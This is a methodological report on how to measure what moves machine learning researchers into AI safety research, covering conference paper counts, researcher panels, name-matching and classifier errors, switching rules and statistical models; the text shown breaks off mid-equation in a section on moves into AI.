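# What moves machine learning researchers into AI safety: evidence from following individual careers

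## The question and why totals cannot answer it

AI safety work is research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (making a system pursue the goals its designers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model) and tests for dangerous abilities. Most of the technical work uses the ordinary methods of machine learning, so many of the people who could do it are already working, or training to work, on something else. Since the mid-2010s charities, companies and more recently governments have spent money to bring them in through introductory courses, research grants, and fellowships that pair a newcomer with an experienced researcher for a few months. Some machine learning researchers have taken up safety work, though most have not. This report is about what moved the individuals who did, but the most visible evidence of the field's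 growth is counts of papers.

In a 2026 classification, a language model sorted all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total in 2019 (9 papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers). The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a similar method on 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including venues for language processing and AI ethics, and counted a paper only if safety was at least a co-equal aim. By that count, the share rose from 0.5% in 2020 (34 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (1,282 papers).

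The two series are close, at 1.5% in both for 2023, 4.2% and 4.0% for 2024, and 6.1% and 6.4% for 2025. Their agreement is slightly less reassuring than it looks, because both counts used models from the DeepSeek family and nearly the same four classes, and the three machine learning conferences supply 59% of Silva's papers. The level also depends heavily on how widely safety is defined. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) counted work on robustness and uncertainty as safety, and when Silva re-sorted 1,882 papers from its safety category, only 27.3% fell in the narrower class. None of this casts much doubt on the rise or its timing, with the sharpest jump between 2023 and 2024.

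### Four ways to reach the same total

The number of safety papers can rise because established researchers switch to safety, because newcomers start their careers in it, because existing safety researchers publish more, or because kinds of work that people already did are relabelled as safety. Probably all four have contributed. Each needs a different explanation, and a funder who wanted more growth would act differently depending on which contributed most.

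Suppose a conference accepts 1,000 papers every year, each by a single author. In one year 10 of them are on safety, and two years later 40 are. It may be that thirty people who had spent years on computer vision dropped it and wrote one safety paper each. Or it may be that thirty vision researchers left for industry, nobody replaced them, and thirty doctoral students published their first papers on safety. The conference's figures are identical either way: 1,000 papers, 40 on safety, a share that has gone from 1% to 4%. Yet in one case thirty established researchers changed topic and in the other none did. A fellowship for mid-career researchers might deserve some credit if the vision researchers switched. If the growth came from students, it deserves none. (The original ten could also have written four papers each, with no new people at all.)

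The real figures are consistent with each of these. The three conferences accepted 2,701 papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025, which left room for many newcomers, whatever they worked on. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts technical safety staff at about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Over the same years, safety papers at the three conferences rose fifteenfold, from 48 to 744. Either the staff began sending far more work to conferences, or much of the work came from people the staff estimate would miss because it is built on a list of known safety organisations. A university group that spends part of its time on safety, for example, would be missed.

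Relabelling is the hardest of the four to see. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as alignment research and later became standard practice across machine learning. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field built on a table of 323 dated events, reports that the number of preprints on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 because it had stopped being a safety topic. Anyone who counts all of those papers as safety work will record a large movement into the field, but much of it will be people using a standard method. The three-conference count has 457 papers under alignment training, a fifth of its safety total, so the problem is sizeable. Authors can also relabel their own work. Both counts rely on titles and abstracts, so a paper whose abstract now opens with the dangers of advanced AI may be classified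 differently from the same experiment written up in 2019.

The programmes hope for a topic switch, meaning a lasting change in what a researcher mainly works on. A single paper is weak evidence of one, even if it is clearly about safety. Roytburg and Miller identified 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics in the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences, with 20,690 authors between them. Of those authors, 4,564 (22%) appeared on two or more of the papers. The figure mixes safety with ethics, and some of the other 78% had arrived too recently to have published a second paper. But many of them probably worked on the topic only briefly, as a student might when helping with a colleague's project.

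### Who stands behind the papers

The people who classified the safety papers at the three conferences also checked whether each paper had a link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder. They searched its front matter and acknowledgements for names from a list, and had a language model confirm every match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 whose full text they could retrieve had one, or 16%. Papers in which they found no such link account for 800 of the 945-paper increase between the two years.

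The list is also broad, covering company laboratories as well as fellowships such as MATS, which places junior researchers with safety mentors. Across all years, about 600 papers have some link to the list. Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, and Open Philanthropy, the field's main philanthropic funder, now called Coefficient Giving, is thanked in the acknowledgements of 120. Papers that came out of training programmes and grants alone must therefore make up less than the 16%.

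As far as money and affiliation go, most of the growth probably came from outside the funded programmes, though this is not proof. The count of 150 is a lower bound, because the search covered only names on the list and could miss a credit deep in an appendix. Its makers estimate that it missed around 10% of affiliations, which would raise the count to about 167 and change little. Informal influence is a larger gap in the data. A doctoral student may work through the free reading list of a safety course, hear a talk at a workshop that a safety funder paid for, or share an office with a former fellow, and the acknowledgements won't mention it. Nobody knows how many of the 804 unlinked papers have this kind of influence behind them.

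The 16% can also overstate the programmes' effect, because a grant named in the acknowledgements may have gone to someone who would have written the same paper on university money. A link is evidence only of contact with a programme, so the true effect could be larger or smaller than 16%.

### Following people, and comparing them

The obvious remedy is to follow the same people over time. A researcher panel does this with one row per researcher per year, which might record how many papers the person published, the share of them on safety, and the person's employer. These records help distinguish the sources of growth. A switcher has several years of rows without safety papers and then several years with them. A newcomer's earliest row is already in safety. A safety researcher who has become more productive has the same topic and a higher paper count. Relabelling is harder to detect, but whoever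 builds the panel can apply one fixed rule to every year's papers and look for people whose label changed while their methods and co-authors did not, though labelling errors may limit this check.

Studies of related questions already make some of these distinctions. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) separates established researchers in natural language processing from new entrants, and looks at where the entrants published their first three papers in the field. It also shows that coarse categories can hide a change of topic. When about 74% of papers were placed in one category, "Artificial Intelligence", researchers who had moved to other venues seemed to have kept to their old topics as closely as those who stayed. Finer categories showed that those who moved had clearly drifted more. Coarse categories could also hide a move from general machine learning into safety.

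*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) uses yearly records on authors from 2011 to 2025 and includes author fixed effects, which give each author a separate baseline. The estimate for each year therefore depends on how far people depart from their own usual level. The model also adjusts for how much each author published that year. The study still finds a rise after 2022 with these controls, so a change in who is publishing cannot fully explain it.

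Knowing who moved and when does not establish the cause. A researcher might complete a safety fellowship in 2023 and publish on safety from 2024. Crediting the fellowship requires knowing the counterfactual, what the same person would have done without it, which nobody can observe. The person's own past is a poor substitute, because people tend to apply for such fellowships when they have already become interested in safety. This prior inclination could explain both the application and the later papers.

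Setting fellows beside other researchers brings the same trouble back in another form. Say that two years on, 60 of 100 fellows do safety work and 20 of 100 other researchers do. (These figures are invented.) The gap is 40 percentage points. Say further that 45 of the fellows would have got there anyway. Then the gap splits in two:

60 − 20 = (60 − 45) + (45 − 20)

The 15 points in the first bracket are the effect on participants, the average difference the fellowship made to those who took part. The remaining 25 points are selection bias, the part of the gap that would exist even if the fellowship did nothing. A programme that keeps good records will have the 60 and can find the 20 with some effort, but no record contains the 45.

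Investigators can estimate what participants would have done without the programme by following a comparison group of people who did not take part but who, as far as anyone can judge, were otherwise headed for similar careers. For a matched comparison group, they pick non-participants who resembled the participants before the programme began, for instance in seniority, subject and publication record. Another option is to use near-miss applicants, whom the programme narrowly turned down. The advantage of this group is that its members also wanted to get in, which a publication record does not capture.

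Early data matter here as much as good matching. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* compares researchers whose papers show strong signs of AI writing with researchers whose papers show few. After matching, the two groups already differed before 2023, and the gap then widened faster than before. An investigator with records only from 2023 onwards would have thought the whole gap was new.

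### The candidate causes and the missing study

The influences that might move a machine learning researcher into safety fall roughly under training, funding, events, colleagues and jobs. Training means courses and fellowships, funding means grants specifically for safety work, and jobs means safety posts at companies, institutes and non-profit groups. The events of most interest are salience shocks, which suddenly draw attention to a problem. The usual example is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Colleagues are supervisors, labmates and co-authors, and their influence is especially hard to establish. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations joined authors on the same side of the divide between safety and ethics. This pattern would appear if colleagues recruit each other, but also if people who already share an interest seek each other out.

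The timing of the rise in paper counts doesn't show what caused it, because several possible causes came close together. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, the FTX Future Fund, a charity tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave $18.7 million to named AI safety recipients between February and August 2022. The exchange collapsed that November, the month ChatGPT came out. Britain and the United States set up safety institutes in 2023, and founders started a record 24 new safety organisations in 2024. The paper counts rose fastest in the middle of this period. A conference paper can easily take a year from idea to publication, so ChatGPT, the grants or the institutes could each explain the jump between 2023 and 2024 about equally well.

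Money and research also do not move together in any simple way. Interpretability has drawn about 37 times the attention in preprints that its roughly $1 million of recorded grants would predict, while funding for governance (work on laws, institutions and policy) outpaced its publications. This does not show that grants do nothing for interpretability. The recorded grants leave out what companies spend on their own interpretability teams, so company jobs may have supported the work that grants did not.

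Telling the causes apart requires following machine learning researchers year by year and comparing those whom a programme, grant or event reached with similar people whom it did not. As of December 2026, no published study appears to do this for AI safety. The closest in design is probably *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), which uses an author-by-year panel drawn from 3.7 million people with computer science papers. However, it models moves into AI as a whole, using predictors such as career age and standing, and does not measure who took a course or won a grant. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers the careers of more than 600 fellowship alumni but includes no non-fellows for comparison, and an audit of 17 AI safety talent programmes found none that had published a comparison group.

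## Building a year-by-year record of each researcher

A panel of machine learning researchers would need the same parts as panels already built for other purposes. The most useful example is *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences*, in which David Jurgens of the University of Michigan asked whether natural language processing researchers had begun to publish at general machine learning conferences instead of their own. He collected 141,710 papers published at 23 venues between 2010 and 2026, and found that 63,132 were about language. He studied venues more than topics, but he had to solve most of the problems that a study of moves into safety would face.

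### Who could switch

The panel starts from a list of people who could switch to safety but have not yet done so, whom statisticians call "at risk." The list might include everyone who published at least three machine learning papers between 2015 and 2020, none of them on safety. The selection should use only information available by the end of 2020, because later information can reflect who went on to switch.

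Jurgens began with 320,775 author identities. Of these, 50,552 had a paper at one of his venues between 2015 and 2020, and 5,403 had at least three language papers in those years that made up at least half of their output. He then kept only the 4,181 who also had a language paper between 2021 and 2026. This rule was meant to remove people who had left research, and it is reasonable for a study of where language researchers publish. But it removed 1,222 people, 23% of the group, including any who had given up language for robotics. A safety study that required at least one later paper on the old topic would likewise exclude the researchers who switched most completely. Jurgens also set up a version without the 2021–2026 filter, which would be the better model for a safety study.

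Newcomers need a separate list because they have no earlier topic to leave. Jurgens defined them in two ways, both requiring at least three first-author language papers. The first group was 3,568 authors whose earliest such paper appeared between 2019 and 2024. The second was 1,228 people whose doctorates began in those years, according to their online records. The first group includes master's students who may not stay in research. The second includes only people who keep an online profile, and 1,010 of them came from OpenReview, a peer-review site that general machine learning conferences adopted before the language conferences did.

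The proportion of researchers who placed most of their first three papers at language venues fell in both groups. In the larger group, it fell from 84% of those who started in 2019 to 74% of those who started in 2024. The agreement is reassuring because the two lists have different faults. However, both lists omit students who tried the topic once and left, and in safety there may be many such students.

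### Linking papers to people

Each paper in Jurgens's collection came with author identifiers from databases such as Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. He treated two records as one person if they shared an identifier, if someone's OpenReview profile listed both, or if they had the same unambiguous name and matching co-authors. Of the 134,891 authors with at least one language paper, 97% had a Semantic Scholar identifier. Only 17.7% had an ORCID, which researchers register for themselves, so most of the links depend on how well software tells people apart.

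Matching papers to researchers can fail by merging two people or splitting one. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026), a paper on Chinese author names, describes how these errors give one profile too much credit or divide a person's credit among several. In a panel of topic switches, they can also create false switches or hide real ones. Suppose a database merges two people called Wei Zhang, one who worked on computer vision until 2021 and one who began publishing on safety in 2022. The panel then records a switch that never happened. If the database instead splits one person who made that move, the panel misses the switch and shows a vision researcher who stopped publishing and a newcomer who started in safety. Splits are probably most common when someone changes employer, email address and co-authors at once, as people often do when they join a safety organisation.

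In *Evaluating authorship disambiguation quality through anomaly analysis on researchers' career transition*, Zhou and Sun (2024) found signs that these errors are common. The last author in biomedicine is normally the head of the laboratory, yet 62% of the 5.8 million authors in OpenAlex who had ever been last author seemed to have reached that position in the year of their first paper. The share who seemed to reach it within five years was about 40% for authors with an ORCID and 70% for those without. Name errors probably explain much of that gap. The 40% is still high, so either those records have errors too or last place is a weaker sign of seniority than people assume.

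A few author records can be badly wrong. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), an audit of 163,008 authors in transport research, found one OpenAlex record for "Long Chen" with more than 490 works from over 120 institutions, which probably combines several people. Splitting one person's work across several records did little harm there, since joining every suspect pair would have added at most 123 links to a network of 83,035. However, the audit compared only records with the same name, so it would have missed a person who published under two spellings.

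More careful matching reduces errors. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012. They matched names, email addresses and affiliations, then used Google Scholar to link the records of people who had changed jobs. When they checked 100 authors by hand, 96 were right. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. If only one researcher in 200 switches in a given year, matching errors could outnumber real switches. But there are few enough apparent switchers to check each one by hand.

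### Labelling the papers

Jurgens used a language model, Gemma 4, to decide from each paper's title and abstract whether its main contribution was about language. His instructions drew on the language conferences' calls for papers, listed topics that fall just outside the field, and gave 16 examples. He hid the venue from the model because it might otherwise have labelled papers by where they appeared, which would have made a comparison between venues circular.

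He then tested the labels against 402 papers labelled by hand. His main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of papers labelled as language that really were) with recall (the share of real language papers that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model's F1 score for identifying language research was 0.96 at language venues, 0.89 at broad AI conferences and 0.85 at general machine learning venues. At the general machine learning venues, recall was 0.92 but precision was only 0.79, so about one in five papers labelled as language research was mislabelled. These papers typically presented a general method that happened to use a language model, such as a way of compressing one. Most papers in a safety panel would also come from general machine learning venues.

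For spotting switches, the false-positive rate (the share of off-topic papers that the model wrongly accepts) matters more than F1. Jurgens's figures imply a rate of roughly 4%. The model labelled 9,705 of 57,173 general machine learning papers as language research. If 21% of those labels were wrong, about 2,040 papers were false positives. The other 7,670 or so are 92% of the real language papers, so there were about 8,330 real ones and 48,840 off-topic ones. The false-positive rate is 2,040 divided by 48,840.

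An error rate of that size is tolerable when about a seventh of the papers are on the topic. In 2019, when safety made up about 0.3% of papers at the three leading conferences, the same error rate would have produced about 13 papers wrongly labeled as safety for every real one. The classification of those conferences must have been more accurate, because it labeled only 9 of 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety. Even if all nine were mistakes, its false-positive rate that year was about 0.3%. The rate may be higher now that many papers on other topics mention alignment or harmful outputs in passing.

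### What counts as a switch

Small labelling errors turn into large errors about people. Take 10,000 machine learning researchers who have never worked on safety, and suppose that each publishes four papers a year, that 50 of them (0.5%) really start safety work this year, and that the classifier wrongly accepts 1% of other papers. (All of these are invented round numbers.) Let p be the false-positive rate and n the number of papers. The chance that someone who did not switch has at least one paper wrongly labelled as safety is:

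1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%

If a first safety paper counts as a switch, about 392 of the 9,950 who stayed put will seem to have entered the field. Even with all 50 real switchers on the list, only 11% of the names on it are right. Requiring two safety papers in the year removes the cases with exactly one false label:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.06%

That leaves about 6 false switchers. The stricter rule also misses some real switchers. If each of the four papers a switcher writes in the first year has an even chance of being on safety, 31% of switchers will have fewer than two safety papers. The list would then be shorter but much more accurate, with about 34 real switchers and 6 false ones.

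The yearly rate of false switches depends heavily on the classifier:

| False-positive rate per paper | One safety paper required | Two in the same year required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.06% |
| 4% | 15.1% | 0.9% |

Against a true rate of 0.5%, the one-paper rule fails even with the best classifier here.

This arithmetic makes the two-paper rule look more reliable than it is, because it treats errors as independent. Someone who studies how models cope with noisy images may have every paper mislabelled for the same reason. The rule also produces more errors if the two papers can fall in different years. Over six years and 24 papers, the chance of two false labels in the same year is about 0.4%, but the chance of two at any time is 2.4%, nearly as high as the 3% who would really have switched by then.

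Random errors would distort a comparison of fellows with other researchers less, because they raise both groups' rates by about the same amount. The comparison would still be biased if fellows learned to describe ordinary work in safety terms.

#### Choosing a rule

Dating a researcher's move into safety from their first safety paper gives the earliest date and misses hardly anyone who publishes on the topic. Apart from the labelling errors, its weakness is that it also counts people who only helped a colleague once.

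Another rule is to count someone as a safety researcher in any year when most of their papers are on safety. This is closer to what "mainly works on" means, and *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* uses a similar majority rule for moves into AI. The rule works badly for people who publish very little or a great deal. If a researcher publishes one paper a year, that paper alone determines their field, so they may appear to switch fields from one year to the next. A professor whose group publishes 20 papers in a year, 8 of them on safety, is not counted as a safety researcher, even though 8 papers may be more than a full-time specialist produces.

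Requiring two or more safety papers within, say, two years is a reasonable compromise, but it favours prolific authors, who can reach two without much commitment. It also makes moves into safety falsely appear to slow at the end of the data, because people who started in the final year have not had time to qualify.

Restricting any of these rules to first- or last-authored papers removes many casual contributions, because the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it. When Jurgens counted all of an author's papers, the average share at general machine learning venues rose by 8.6 percentage points between 2015–2020 and 2021–2026, but it rose by only 5.6 points when he counted just first- and last-authored papers. In safety, the restriction would miss engineers in the middle of long author lists, and it would still count papers whose last author may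 only be following a student's interest.

Job records can track researchers without relying on their papers. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (Yan and Ni, 2026) used yearly staff lists from American research universities and counted a move when a professor had none of the same employers from one year to the next. It found 12,207 moves by 11,535 people. The study could link about 81% of professors on the lists to publication records with reasonable confidence, and it left out anyone who quit academia. Nobody keeps such a list for company researchers, many of whom have a title like "research scientist" whatever they study. A professor can also take up safety without changing jobs. Still, job records are the best evidence for people who do safety work but publish little of it.

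None of these rules is good enough alone. A sensible main definition of a move into safety might require two safety papers within two years, at least one as first or last author, and more safety work in the following two years. For anyone who stops publishing, job records could show whether they still work on safety. The analysis should then be repeated under looser and stricter rules. A finding that holds only under the first-paper rule probably comes from passing interest or labelling errors.

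### Changing venue without changing topic

A panel built from a few conferences can also make a change of venue look like a change of topic. If the panel covers only machine learning venues, a researcher who has long published safety papers at language conferences and then publishes one at ICLR will look like a newcomer to the field. Silva's ten conferences included 14,605 papers from language venues and 1,708 from venues on ethics and society, so leaving those venues out could create a sizeable gap. Citations give researchers a reason to make this move. Jurgens estimated that papers at general machine learning venues get 75% to 118% more citations than similar papers at language venues.

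He separated the two kinds of change with an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a method that economists devised to break down wage gaps. Let w be the share of the group's papers on a given topic in the earlier period, and s the share of that topic's papers that went to general machine learning venues. Let w′ and s′ be the same shares in the later period, and S and S′ the overall share at those venues. Summing over topics:

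S′ − S = Σ(w′ − w)s + Σw(s′ − s) + Σ(w′ − w)(s′ − s)

The first sum is the part due to people changing topic. The second is the part due to the same topics going to different venues, and the third is the part due to both changing together.

Suppose a group sends 10% of its translation papers and 40% of its language-model papers to machine learning venues. Language models then grow from 20% to 40% of its work, and the share of language-model papers sent to those venues rises to 50%. The overall share sent there rises from 16% to 26%. Of those 10 points, 6 come from the change of topic, 2 from the change of venue and 2 from both together. Repeating the calculation with the later period as the baseline and averaging the two results, as Jurgens did, splits the last 2 points equally, giving 7 points for topic and 3 for venue.

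In his data, the share of papers at general machine learning venues rose by 8.0 points when he used OpenAlex's topic categories, and 4.7 of those points (58%) came from a change of venue. He concluded that authors were mostly sending the same kind of work to different venues. When he sorted the papers into 50 finer groups by the similarity of their text, the share rose by 11.9 points, of which 5.8 (49%) came from a change of venue. (The totals differ, perhaps because many machine learning papers have no OpenAlex topic.) His conclusion therefore depends on how finely he divides topics, as did his comparison of authors who moved with those who stayed.

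### Two models for the finished panel

One way to analyse the panel is to estimate the switching hazard, the probability that a researcher who has not yet switched does so in a given year. A discrete-time hazard model has this form:

hᵢₜ = Pr(Tᵢ = t | Tᵢ ≥ t)

log[hᵢₜ / (1 − hᵢₜ)] = αₜ + βDᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ

Here i is the researcher, t is the year, Tᵢ is the year they switch, and hᵢₜ is the hazard. The left side of the second line is the log odds of switching. The term αₜ is a baseline for each year, which lets everyone's odds rise after an event such as the release of ChatGPT. Dᵢₜ is 1 if the researcher had completed a fellowship before year t and 0 otherwise. Xᵢₜ stands for other traits, such as years since first publication, and β and γ are the numbers to estimate.

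Each researcher contributes one row per year, up to and including the year they switch. Someone who has not switched when the data end contributes only rows without a switch, which leaves open whether they switch later. If β were 0.69, a fellowship would be associated with twice the odds of switching in a given year. A hazard of 0.5% a year without a fellowship would correspond to about 1% with one, and the chance of switching within five years would be 4.9% instead of 2.5%.

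The model is good at describing who switches and when. But it compares different people, so β includes any prior inclination to switch that X does not capture. A fellowship's effect can also appear to fade when it hasn't, because the keenest fellows switch first and those who remain were always less likely to switch.

A researcher fixed-effects model compares people with their own past:

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + λₜ + βDᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

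Now yᵢₜ is the share of researcher i's papers in year t that are on safety, aᵢ is the researcher's own baseline, λₜ is the effect of whatever moved everyone that year, and εᵢₜ is what remains unexplained. D, X, β and γ are as before, except that β is now a change in the share rather than in the odds. Ignoring X, if the safety share rose from 2% to 20% for fellows and from 2% to 6% for other researchers over the same years, β would be 18 − 4 = 14 percentage points.

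This model can estimate how much more safety work people do after a fellowship, beyond the general trend. The baseline aᵢ removes all constant differences between people, including a steady interest in safety, but not an interest that was growing when they applied. The two models are hard to combine because each person switches at most once, which leaves little data for estimating a personal baseline for switching.

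To look for growth of that kind, researchers often replace the single term βDᵢₜ with a separate term for each year before and after the event, usually leaving out the year just before it as the reference. Yan and Ni did this for professors who changed university. After the move, movers' output rose from its earlier baseline by about 1.2 to 1.8 papers a year more than that of professors who had not moved. But movers' output had already been rising. Once Yan and Ni subtracted each mover's earlier trend, output was on average only about 3% higher than that trend predicted, so most of the apparent benefit of moving was a continuation of earlier growth.

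This check would be harder to run on a safety panel. Everyone on the list of people at risk has no earlier safety papers by definition, so their publication records before a fellowship look the same whether or not they were already interested in safety. Even someone who had read about alignment for two years and decided to change direction before applying would show no safety papers. Detecting that earlier interest requires other data, such as past applications and course enrolments.

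### People who disappear from the data

Studies of scientific careers usually treat the end of publishing as the end of research. *Quantifying attrition in science* (2024) did so for two cohorts of 142,776 and 232,843 scientists in 38 countries. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) counted scientists as having left after three years without a paper, and excluded people whose status was unclear. *Survivors in science* (2025) kept only scientists with at least 10 publications, including one between 2020 and 2023. Each of these rules would either count a researcher who joined a company's safety team in 2018 and published nothing afterward as having left science, or exclude them from the sample.

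Such cases may be getting more common. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a literature review, describes a study by Jurowetzki and colleagues of 143,000 AI researchers between 2000 and 2021, which found that moves from universities to companies became more frequent. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of papers with a company author at five AI conferences has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021. The share could have fallen only because the number of university papers grew faster, but the decline is also consistent with companies publishing less.

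Dropping researchers who stop publishing can badly distort a result. Suppose that out of 100 fellows, 70 still publish, 20 of them on safety, and 30 have stopped publishing. Counting only those who still publish gives a switching rate of 29%. The true rate could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the other 30 work on safety, to 50%, if all of them do. Looking up where those 30 now work would narrow this range more than any statistical correction.

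Bao and colleagues' results depend on what they assume about researchers who dropped out of their data. After 2012, when deep learning took off, researchers in their cohort who stayed closer to their earlier work had less-cited papers. Each 10-point rise in similarity, on a 100-point scale, went with a fall of about 1.8 percentile points in citation rank. Those who left the two conferences tended to be junior and less productive, but after adjusting for such differences, they had not been noticeably more or less attached to their old topics. The fall was slightly larger, at 1.9 points, when Bao and colleagues assumed that leavers kept their earlier level of citations, but it disappeared when they assumed that leavers' later work had no impact.

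They think the second assumption is far too harsh, and their evidence on who left supports this. Such confidence would be less justified for a safety panel, because taking a safety job at a company can itself remove a researcher from the data.

They also tried to find leavers through preprints, starting with a random sample of 40, but gave up because 67.5% of the searches returned three or more different researchers. The site's author search recognised only a surname and an initial. Looking up each person by hand is feasible for a fellowship with a few hundred alumni, but the comparison group needs an equally thorough search. Otherwise, the fellows will appear to succeed more often only because someone searched harder for them.

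### The delay before a paper appears

A panel dates a switch by publication, but the researcher decided to switch earlier. A student who begins a safety project in January 2023, starts a fellowship in June and publishes in December will seem to have switched after starting the fellowship. Publication delays can also hide a fellowship's real effect. If another fellow begins a first safety project that June and two conferences reject the paper, the panel may show nothing until 2025, and an evaluation that stops at the end of 2024 will count that fellow as not having switched.

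The length of the delay is hard to measure. In Bao and colleagues' panel, the number of cohort members observed in a year dropped from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, then recovered to 841 by 2022. They attribute the slow recovery to the time people needed to adapt to deep learning. The drop is weak evidence of this, because they chose people who had published at least once by 2012, and occasional authors would tend to be missing from later years even if the field hadn't changed. The recovery is more suggestive, but the conferences were also growing and had room for more papers.

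Dating work by its first public draft would remove the wait for peer review, though not the months of research before it. Another partial remedy is to leave a gap around the event, as Yan and Ni did in one check by ignoring the year of the move and comparing the three years before it with the three years after. Jurgens tried different dividing lines between his two periods, from 2017 to 2022, and found a shift towards general machine learning venues every time, though its size ranged from 1.6 to 9.0 percentage points. If a result for a fellowship appears only when the "after" period begins in the year of the fellowship, it probably reflects work that was already under way.

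## What career records show about who changes topic and what it costs

Researchers have used panels like these to study when in their careers scientists change topic and how their work fares afterwards. Hardly any of this research concerns AI safety, but it gives some idea of how common such changes are and what a researcher considering a move might lose.

### Switching often and moving for good

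Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, studied 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in American Physical Society journals. They linked any two of a physicist's papers that shared a reference, then used an algorithm to find clusters in the resulting network. They counted each cluster of three or more papers as a topic. For half of the physicists, the three largest clusters contained over 70% of their papers.

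The main measure, the switching probability, is the chance that a physicist's next paper falls in a different cluster from the last one. It started low, rose until about the 20th year of a career and then declined a little. The most productive tenth of physicists switched less than average for roughly the first 12 years of their careers and more than average after that. The tenth with the most citations per paper switched less than average at every stage. The main patterns were similar for 15,373 physicists with at least 20 papers, and for a separate set of computer scientists.

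Zeng and colleagues conclude that switching topics often early on may harm a career, and suggest that funders give young scientists follow-up grants on topics they already know. But their evidence is a correlation, which is weak support for either claim. They note that a young physicist may switch often because the work is dull or too hard to make progress on, in which case low output causes the switching. The sample also includes only people who published at least 20 papers in physics, so it leaves out those who changed topic early and left the field, whether or not they were happy to leave.

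A bigger problem for a study of moves into safety is that the switching probability barely reflects lasting moves. A physicist whose papers alternate between topics A and B, as ABABABAB, has switched at all seven opportunities without leaving either topic. One whose papers run AAAABBBB has moved from A to B but switched only once in seven. Over the twentieth century, physicists' switching probability rose while the number of topics in a career stayed about the same. This happened because they increasingly worked on several topics at once, so the finding is mostly about alternating between topics.

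By contrast, *Become a better you* (2021) found that among more than 14,000 physicists, those who had changed research direction more had gained more in citation impact, and they published no more slowly than those who stayed with familiar topics. The two results can both be true because the measure of direction change was uncorrelated with the probability of switching among topics. A physicist whose successive papers were on topics AAAABBBB would score high on direction change and low on switching.

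The two studies also measured different outcomes: Zeng and colleagues measured how well cited people were, and *Become a better you* measured how much their impact had changed. A physicist whose early papers drew little notice has more reason to try something else and more room to improve, so those who moved furthest might have improved the most even if moving didn't cause the improvement. The comparison also favours people who established themselves in the new area, because anyone who tried and gave up has no later papers there to count.

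The disagreement is wider than these two studies. The literature review in *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) cites work from 2018 which found that scientists who kept to one theme had more influence, and work from 2022 which found that high performers, especially early in their careers, tended to explore emerging and interdisciplinary topics. The topics people move to may explain part of the disagreement. The finding that young physicists who frequently switch topics publish less is weak evidence about what would happen to a doctoral student who makes one permanent move into safety.

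### Computer scientists who move into AI

The largest study close to machine learning is *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, by Beichen Lu, Honglin Bao and colleagues. They took 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and followed the 3.7 million authors who had at least two. Each paper belonged to AI, systems or theory. For each year an author published, Lu and colleagues labelled that author with the subfield in which they had published most that year. They counted a move whenever an author's label differed from the one in their previous active year. They found 918,862 moves, of which 53.81% were into AI.

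About 494,000 moves between AI, systems and theory ended in AI, and the other 424,000 either left AI or went between systems and theory. The paper describes this as over half of topic-shifting researchers moving into AI, but that figure counts moves, so someone who goes back and forth is counted several times. The figure also hides how many moves left AI. On balance AI gained at least 70,000, but there may have been as many as 86 moves out for every 100 moves in. AI was also a large field to move into, accounting for 40% of computer science papers in 2017 and over 55% in 2025.

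Lu and colleagues also report that AI had a net inflow in every year. But their formula for inflow includes newcomers whose first label is AI, so the inflow figures combine people who switched to AI with people who started there.

Some of the recorded moves are probably not real changes of topic. The regression discussed below has 3,721,331 rows, each comparing one active year with the previous one. If those are all the available pairs, the label changed in about a quarter of them, and it is hard to believe that people make lasting changes in what they work on that often. The yearly rule is bound to produce false moves among people who publish little. A systems researcher with 30% of their papers under AI would get the AI label in 30% of years if they published one paper a year, but if they published nine, AI papers would form a majority in only about 10% of years. Lu and colleagues found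 that authors were less likely to move in years when they published a great deal, and more likely to move after a gap in publishing. They interpret both findings as facts about behaviour, but noisy labels would produce the first and could well contribute to the second.

#### The two peaks

To see who moved into AI, Lu and colleagues fitted a logit, a model of the log odds that a given author moves in a given year. It resembles the hazard model, except that the same person can move more than once:

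log odds of moving into AI = β₁·age + β₂·age² + β₃·status + β₄·status² + controls + year effects

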